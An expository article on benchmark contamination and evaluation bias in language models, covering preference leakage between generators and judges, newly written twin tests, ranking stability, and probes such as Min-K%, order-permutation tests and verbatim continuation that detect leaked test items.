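Public releases narrow the gap between developers, but they give everyone prompts to train on. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year. In April 2026, Arena published the full history of its leaderboards, which lets outsiders study the ratings but contains no prompts.

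### Preference leakage

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A developer can avoid this bias by using a judge that is not one of the models being tested. The bias may still return if the judge, or a closely related model, generated the training data for one of those models.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define this problem with three models. A generator G writes completions for a training set, a student S trains on them, and a judge J scores the student's completions. Preference leakage occurs when

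E[score from J, which is related to G] > E[score from J′, which is unrelated to G]

Both sides are averages over the same prompts and the student's completions to them. J′ must be about as good as J at judging quality, because otherwise any generous judge would satisfy the inequality. The definition covers three kinds of relatedness:

- **Same model:** G and J are identical.
- **Inheritance:** a developer made one of them by fine-tuning the other, or by training a model on the other's outputs.
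- **Same family:** G and J are different versions or sizes from one series, such as GPT, with similar designs and training data.

Researchers cannot easily find a J′ that matches J in everything except its relation to G, so Li and colleagues compared students in pairs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned one copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three students answered the prompts of ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three generators judged their answers.

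For two students A and B, let W(A, A) be A's win rate over B when A's own generator is the judge, and M(A) the average of A's win rates under the two generators. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(A, A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

Suppose each generator gives its own student a win rate of 60%, so that the other generator gives that student 40%. M is then 50% for both students, and the score is 20%. The results for two base models were:

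| Base model | The two generators and judges | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

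If the bias is symmetrical, the 28.7% in the first row means that each judge gave its own student a win rate of about 64%, while the other judge gave that student about 36%. A gap this large could easily reverse a ranking.

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that these judges are fair. If both favor the same style, they will agree about the two students even when human readers would disagree. A high score also does not show which judge is wrong, because the main experiment has no human votes to compare with the judges' verdicts.

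Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues then varied the relation between generator and judge:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same training prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different training prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

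In the inheritance experiments, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a new student. When the original teacher model acted as judge, it favoured this "grandchild" almost as strongly as its own student. A developer could therefore gain an advantage with GPT-4o as the judge without training on its outputs directly, by using text from a smaller open model that was trained on them.

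The bias also grew with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students in each family showed more bias than the larger ones. Researchers have found the opposite pattern for memorised test questions. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting.

The average score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generators only chose between pairs of completions and the students trained on those choices. This result matters for reward models, which also train on such choices. If related models labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model could score well by predicting their shared preferences. The experiment did not include reward models, so the size of that effect is unknown.

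### Why new prompts do not remove the bias

All the students in the main experiment trained on the same 30,000 prompts. If some of those prompts also appeared in a test, every student had the same exposure to them. Only the completions differed, so they must have caused the judges' disagreement.

The inheritance experiments support this conclusion. Changing the prompts for the second round of training did not lower the leakage score, which was 22.3% with different prompts and 19.3% with the same ones. The rise is too small to suggest that new prompts increase leakage.

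Suppose a generator usually opens with a one-line summary and then gives a bulleted list. A student trained on its answers will do the same for the sea-salt prompt, for a question about brown leaves, and for a prompt that someone writes tomorrow. If the judge scores that format higher, the student gains an advantage on all of them. Keeping the test prompts secret prevents a model from memorising answers but not from learning a style.

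Li and colleagues tested this explanation by having another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the completions before the judges evaluated them. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed differences in style, and to 9.8% when it removed differences in format. Changing only the wording also lowered the score, to 11.2%, so part of the reduction may have come from having one model rewrite everything. For the students of Llama and Gemini, the reductions were much smaller.

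The judges do not seem to need to recognise their students. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' completions, they did no better than guessing. The completions did differ recognisably, since a small classifier the researchers trained could tell which of the three students had written one 82.4% of the time.

Preference leakage may also have contributed to the gain from Arena data in Cohere's fine-tuning experiment. The judge was GPT-4o, and Arena conversations include many completions from OpenAI's models. If the training mixture contained those completions, the fine-tuned models may have learned a style that GPT-4o scores highly. A second judge from another company, or a sample of human votes, would help show how much preference leakage contributed.

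There is much less evidence from public leaderboards. Li and colleagues studied three Vicuna models, which had been trained on ChatGPT conversations. The models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, than on Chatbot Arena. With only three models, that gap could easily be due to chance or to a difference between the two sets of prompts.

Human votes can also help correct a judge. On pairs of completions that people had already labelled, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly preferred models related to it 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred their opponents. Neither paraphrasing the completions nor telling the judge to avoid bias reduced this gap, but adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

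## Comparing old tests with newly written ones

Evaluators can look for an exposure effect without access to training data. They write a twin test, which is meant to match an old test in content and difficulty, and give both to the same models. If exposure raised a model's score on the old test, the model should do worse on the twin. It will also do worse if the new items are harder, so a drop is weak evidence of exposure until evaluators have estimated the difference in difficulty.

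### Subtracting the difference in difficulty

The best estimate comes from models that cannot have seen the old test. Suppose that evaluators write 1,000 problems to match an old test of the same size, and that a recent model solves 80% of the old problems and 74% of the new ones. Three models whose training ended before the old test came out solve 66% and 64% on average. Exposure cannot explain their 2-point drop, so the evaluators put it down to harder items and subtract it:

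(80 − 74) − (66 − 64) = 4 points

This estimate of the exposure effect is rough. With 1,000 items in each test, the recent model's drop has a margin of error of 3.7 points from chance alone. The comparison models' drop also has an error, but part of it cancels out because all the models answer the same items.

The subtraction also assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points. But a model that solves 3% of the old test cannot lose more than 3 points, however hard the new one is. The comparison models should therefore be about as capable as the model suspected of contamination, and such models become harder to find as a test ages.

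### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers used this design on image classifiers before language models. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. The benchmark's creators had documented how they chose the pictures from a larger collection, so others could repeat the process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes replications of both CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. The researchers drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Models had been tuned on both benchmarks for almost ten years, so adaptive overfitting seemed likely.

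Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new tests, and L_D and L_D′ are the error rates on the populations that the two tests sample. The first bracket is the effect of fitting the model to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point in either direction.

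One model's scores cannot separate overfitting from difficulty, but a long series of models can help. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should make their scores drop further. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
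| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Every model Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points. Each one-point gain on an old test thus came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. They concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models'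 ImageNet accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original test.

The CIFAR-10 trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with accuracy near 100% may lose only a few points even when its error rate rises sharply. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the much older random-features method's nearly doubled. The ImageNet result is more convincing, since even the best model's accuracy was well below 100%. Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became dominant on the benchmark, lost about as many points as the best networks.

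### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a twin of GSM8K called GSM1k. They matched it to the original as follows:

1. Show an annotator three GSM8K problems that take about N steps to solve, and ask for a new problem that also takes N steps. The annotators used no language models.
2. Have someone else solve each problem, and discard it if the answers differ. After this check and a quality audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained.
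3. Remove another 170 problems, so that the answers are about as large as those in GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

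GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021, served as comparison models that had not seen either test. Each model scored about the same on both tests. But both models are weak, and when a model fails most problems on both tests, its scores are little evidence of which test is harder.

The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. Leading models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families showed little or no drop. For a single model that scores about 70%, a gap of up to 3.7 points could be due to chance, so a consistent gap across a family is better evidence than one model's result.

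Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's rank correlation = 0.6, r² = 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. But training on GSM8K's official practice problems would also make test problems in the same style more predictable, so the correlation does not prove that the test itself leaked.

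Even a model with a clear gap may be good at arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

A model with no gap between its old and new test scores may still have seen the old test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

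A new test can also be so similar to the original that exposure to the original raises scores on both. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR reasoning test, its score on the other half rose just as much. A new test written in the same form as MuSR might therefore have shown no drop in score, despite the model's heavy exposure to the original.

### Rewritten coding tasks

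Evaluators can also alter existing items, which takes less work than writing a new test. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which is based on 89 tasks from DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 software engineering tasks, which its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the public projects involved. MaxxBench changes a task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solution and tests to match.

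*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of its attempts at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The models attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice. The small number of tasks probably adds more uncertainty than the small number of attempts. If the change in success rate has a standard deviation of 45 points across tasks, each drop has a margin of error of about 9 points. In that case, both drops are probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

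The cause of the drops is harder to establish. The replication attributes them to "benchmaxxing", or narrow practice for a benchmark without access to its test items. A developer might generate similar tasks, tune the model to the expected answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. A search of the training data would find no leaked items, but the score would still overstate how well the model handles slightly different tasks. A twin test can reveal this inflation but cannot distinguish it from the effect of leaked items.

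The altered tasks may also be harder to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing any prompts, and the average score fell by 14.56 points, about as much as the drops on MaxxBench. If the rewritten MaxxBench tests are stricter than the originals, every model will score lower regardless of what it trained on.

New tests can have faults, too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because the older test was contaminated. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. If 10% of the tasks in a twin were impossible to pass and the rest were as hard as the originals, a model that scored 80% on the old test would score 72% on the twin. A model that scored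 40% would lose only 4 points, so subtracting the weaker model's drop from the stronger model's would still leave an error of 4 points.

The replication did not include a model known to be unexposed, but GPT-5.5 would be a good candidate because OpenAI released it in April 2026, a month before DeepSWE came out. It led DeepSWE with 70%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, so it is not much weaker than the two models in the replication. If the April version also lost about 14 points on MaxxBench, harder tasks or stricter tests would explain most of the drop. If it lost only 3 points, the other models' larger drops would point to leaked items or narrow practice.

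The same control would help with other altered tests. At ICML 2026, Zheng, Lin and colleagues reported an average drop of 31.2% across variants of coding problems. They designed the variants to stress the models' reasoning, so some of the drop may come from the variants being harder.

Preference benchmarks are harder to match because the difficulty of an item depends on its completions as well as its prompt. Suppose evaluators replace the sea-salt prompt with an equally simple question about rainbows but collect completions from newer models. If both completions are good, a reward model will pick the better one less often, even if it has never seen either prompt. Reward models score lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but the drop is difficult to interpret because RewardBench 2 was also designed to be harder.

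### Splitting a test by date

Evaluators don't need to write a matching second test if the original keeps getting new problems from the same source. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects coding problems and records when each one appeared (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on problems that appeared before and after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data.

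Newer problems may be harder, so this comparison needs a control as well. A model with a later cutoff can provide one. In this invented example, model A's training data ends in March and model B's ends in June:

| Model | Problems from January to March | Problems from April to June | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff in March | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| B, cutoff in June | 64% | 62% | 2 |

Model B could have trained on problems from both periods, so its 2-point drop suggests that the later ones are slightly harder. Subtracting those 2 points from model A's drop leaves an exposure effect of about 10 points. The later problems had been online for less time, so model B probably had less exposure to them, in which case this estimate is too low.

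Dates can mislead in other ways. A developer may state the cutoff for pretraining but use newer data in fine-tuning. A contest may also reword an old problem, so a problem with a recent date is not necessarily unseen.

Another way to split a test is by how closely its items resemble the training data. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who did this in 2024 with HumanEval and MBPP. Models scored between 32% and 62.5% better on the items most similar to pretraining data than on the least similar ones. Exposure probably explains part of this gap, but common types of programming problem are likely to be easier and more frequent in the data.

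These comparisons are useful when scores rise quickly. Ganhotra notes that the score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone does not show how much came from better models and how much from exposure to the tasks. Testing the same models on new tasks of the same kind would help separate the two.

### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of the Ladder, has studied why benchmarks drive progress despite their flaws. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning." He defends them largely on the grounds that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if all their scores are wrong. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better needs only the ranking.

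The image replications support this view. But inflated scores preserve the order only if the inflation is similar for all models, or smaller than the real differences between them. For example, models A and B might score 74% and 71% without exposure. A stays ahead if exposure adds 5 points to both, but B leads by 77% to 76% if exposure adds 2 points to A and 6 to B.

Adaptive overfitting may affect all the models in a field about equally, because everyone tunes on the same test and borrows the methods that work. Contamination can vary much more between models, since it depends on what each developer put in its training data. It could therefore change the rankings of language models, even though rankings on ImageNet held up through ten years of tuning.

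Recent coding tests show larger changes in rank. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compared eight models on the new benchmark and on its predecessor:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 2 → 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 3 → 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 4 → 3 |
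| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 5 → 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 6 → 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 7 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 8 → 7 |

FrontierCode 2.0's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in the earlier version, and its tasks have 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score at all. The two versions are therefore not closely matched, and the lower scores on the new one are unsurprising. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swapped places, but their scores on the earlier version were only 0.3 points apart.

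All the other changes came from SWE-2, which fell behind three models it had led by 2.4 to 3 points. A straight line fitted to the other seven models' scores predicts about 34% for SWE-2 on the new test, ten points more than it got. Its developers may have tuned it too closely to tasks like those in FrontierCode 1.1, or it may be worse at large code changes. A new test of the same kind as version 1.1, with tasks of the same size and equally strict grading, could help show which explanation is right.

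Rankings can also change when the prompts stay the same but the tests become stricter. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leader fell to fifth place, and another agent rose from 25th to 14th. The old and new rankings were still similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the old ranking was a poor guide to which agent was best.

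The choice of models partly explains why the ImageNet ranking looks much more stable. Recht and colleagues included methods from a whole decade, with accuracies on the old test from about 21% to 83%, and no plausible difference in overfitting could have put AlexNet ahead of NASNet. The top 30 agents on a current leaderboard are much closer together, so small differences in luck, grading or exposure can reorder them. Even on ImageNet, the models ranked first and fourth on the old test were only 0.4 points apart and changed places on the new one.

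Larger leads can be reversed when some models have seen much more of a test than others. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, falls from first to last among four base models when it gets no credit for its leaked items.

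## Probing finished models for signs of exposure

When a developer keeps its training data private and nobody has written a twin test, researchers can look for traces of a test in the finished model. Some probes measure how much probability the model assigns to the test's text. Others try to get the model to reproduce test items from memory.

### Unusually probable text

A model should find a test it has trained on easier to predict, so the simplest probe is its loss on the test's text. But most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, and they dilute the signal. Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages over only the K% of tokens that the model finds least probable:

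Min-K% score = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)

Here E is the set of those least probable tokens. Suppose that each of the nine words in "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty" is one token and that K is 20, so E contains about two words. A model that has never seen the prompt might give "ten-year-old" a probability of 0.002 and "sea" a probability of 0.01, for a score of −5.4. After exposure, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.2, for a score of −2.3.

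This probe needs the probability of each token, which open-weight models provide but most commercial services do not. It also needs a threshold, because every model gives stock phrases high scores. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a probe separates exposed from unexposed text. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed item scores higher than a randomly chosen unexposed one, so guessing gives 50%.

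In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then applied ten probes to the model's own answers. Min-K% and two similar probes had an average AUROC of about 73%. LiRA, which also uses a reference model to estimate how probable the text would be without exposure, reached 89%.

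Exposure in pretraining is harder to detect. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open base models on text that was in their pretraining data and on text published later. Min-K% separated the two kinds of dataset with an AUROC of only 60%. A Min-K% score alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a text was in a model's pretraining data.

### Preference for the published order

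The order of a benchmark's items is often arbitrary. A model that has memorised the file may still assign a higher probability to the published order than to others, which would be unexpected from a model that has never seen the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a permutation test.

In a small invented case, a benchmark has three items, published in the order A, B, C. A researcher joins them into one text in each of the six possible orders and records the log probability that the model gives each text:

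| Order | Log probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (published) | −61.0 |
| B, A, C | −63.5 |
| B, C, A | −63.9 |
| C, B, A | −64.1 |
| A, C, B | −64.2 |
| C, A, B | −64.8 |

The published order comes first, but in an unexposed model this would happen by chance one time in six, so the result proves little. With five items there are 120 orders, and the same result would have a probability of 0.8%. A real benchmark has far too many orders to try, so the researcher draws m random ones and calculates

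p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 random orders score higher than the published one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. With m random orders, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster version. It splits the benchmark into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 items, and shuffles the items within each. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

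Oren and colleagues checked how much exposure the test can detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten small test sets. The p-values were below one in ten billion for all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data. The three that appeared only once showed no sign of exposure. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

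They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across about 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck was roughly 3%.

A low p-value is strong evidence if the published order is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to 7-billion-parameter models and flagged all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQUAD, a reading test. Reading tests often keep questions about the same passage together, and that order may be more predictable than a random one for any model. The base Gemma model was not flagged, which suggests that grouping does not explain everything, but a benchmark shuffled before publication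 would give a clearer answer.

A high p-value makes it unlikely that the model trained on many exact copies of the file, but the model may still have seen paraphrases or single items. This limitation is serious for preference benchmarks because people who compile fine-tuning data usually store each prompt as a separate example. A model could therefore train on every prompt in AlpacaEval without seeing them in their published order. The test also needs token probabilities, although the paper's title refers to "black box" models.

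### Completing a half-shown item

A researcher who can see only a model's text output can give the model the first half of a test item and ask for the rest. An exact reconstruction suggests that the model has memorised the item, if the missing half was hard to guess. The numbers in an arithmetic problem are usually hard to guess, but a model could complete "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is" with "salty" without ever having seen the prompt.

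He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, tested this probe on four open models. They labelled mathematics problems as contaminated if a model could complete them exactly, so the probe necessarily identified 100% of those problems. Versions reworded by another model provided a more informative test, and completion identified only 4% to 19% of them. Perplexity, a measure based on the same token probabilities as loss, identified 29% to 38% for three of the models. For the fourth, it identified 64% but also flagged 42% of the supposedly clean problems.

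Even with the original wording, the completion test flagged 9% to 14% of the clean problems. Some of these flags may have been correct. He and colleagues describe the clean problems as newer than the models, but one source, Minerva Math, dates from 2022.

Their own method tracks the probability of each digit of the answer from layer to layer, because models seem to settle on memorised answers in earlier layers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it flagged 63% of the reworded problems and 2% of the clean ones. But it needs open weights and works only for numerical answers. It also flagged at most 45% of a set of problems after He and colleagues had fine-tuned a model on them 32 times over, though the model could complete up to 79% of them exactly.

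### Writing out items that the model was never shown

The continuation probe gives the model no part of the item it is looking for. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used it in November 2026 on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. For each question, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model a few solved examples in a fixed format, followed by one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after its answer, up to a fixed length, by switching off the usual signals to stop.
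3. Compare every further question it writes with the rest of the test, leaving out the current question and the solved examples.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the model has reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer.

The comparison ignores capital letters and spacing but allows no paraphrase. For programming tests, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own reference program, and a different program that works does not count. The share of items leaked by each model varied widely:

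| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When given one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in the order of the test file, including the file's misspelling "examble". When given one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test exactly, again in order. These matches are very strong evidence that the model trained on the test files or copies of them.

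WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or so, and a model that sees one can guess the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it, but the researchers do not treat those matches as evidence of exposure.

The probe needs only the model's text output, but it works best on base models, which naturally continue a list of questions, whereas chat models usually answer and stop. A negative result means only that the model did not recite the item within the length limit, which was 256 tokens for MMLU and 4,096 for GPQA. The low MMLU figures may therefore partly reflect the shorter outputs.

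### The Anti-Hack score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also estimates how much the models' scores depend on leaked items. Its Anti-Hack score marks every leaked item wrong, even if the model answered it correctly, and keeps the number of items the same. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the scores were:

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack, full item matched | Anti-Hack, question matched |
|---|---|---|---|
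| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It also comes last when a match on the question alone counts as a leak, so its position does not depend on the matching rule.

The Anti-Hack score has two opposing biases. It can be too high because strict matching misses leaks. A model that has learned a paraphrase of a problem or another solution to it still gets full credit. HumanEval+, for example, reuses HumanEval's prompts with more thorough tests and its own reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the prompts, but it reproduced both the prompt and the matching program for only 6.1% of the problems. Its Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is therefore 78.66% under the strict rule and 1.22% if reproducing the prompt alone counts as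 a leak.

The Anti-Hack score can also be too low, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA, so its Anti-Hack score there could not exceed 14.6%, however capable it was. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that did not leak gives the model's accuracy on those items:

| Benchmark | ERNIE, original score | ERNIE, Anti-Hack | ERNIE, items not flagged | DeepSeek, original score |
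|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% | 84.2% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 50.9% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE's eight-point lead over DeepSeek disappears, so exposure probably produced most of it. On the other two benchmarks, ERNIE still does slightly better than DeepSeek. This calculation also has weaknesses, since some of the remaining items may have leaked without being recited, and the recited items may have been easier or harder than the rest. But it suggests that ERNIE's fall to last place is due more to memorisation than to low ability.

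The score also penalises the cleaner models for their WinoGrande matches. Those account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

### Recall of hidden test rules

Tests for coding agents often include checks that the agent never sees. If an agent states a requirement found only in these checks as though it were part of the task, it may have learned the requirement in training.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported this behaviour in Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model stated hidden rules from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

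*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then ran its own replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. It measured the share of tasks on which a judge model found at least one rule that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt at the task | 14.3% (9 of 63 tasks) | 1.6% (1 of 63) |
| Asked to list its instructions | 51.5% (34 of 66 tasks) | 9.1% (6 of 66) |

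If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a gap as large as the one in ordinary attempts would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In the second setting, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged it to invent instructions. K3's 9.1% is a rough estimate of how often that happens.

Not every match proves recall. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks, but harmony textbooks also give standard ranges for each voice. The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was guessing sensible rules should have followed the new instructions.

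The comparison with K3 suggests that any exposure happened late in training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If that training used Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, the model could have learned some rules because obeying them earned a reward. Exact numbers would be harder to learn this way, unless error messages revealed them.

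### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the two reasons.

The evidence of faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

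- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them would score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. This would limit the benchmark's usefulness even if no model had seen it.

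Part of the evidence of contamination is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

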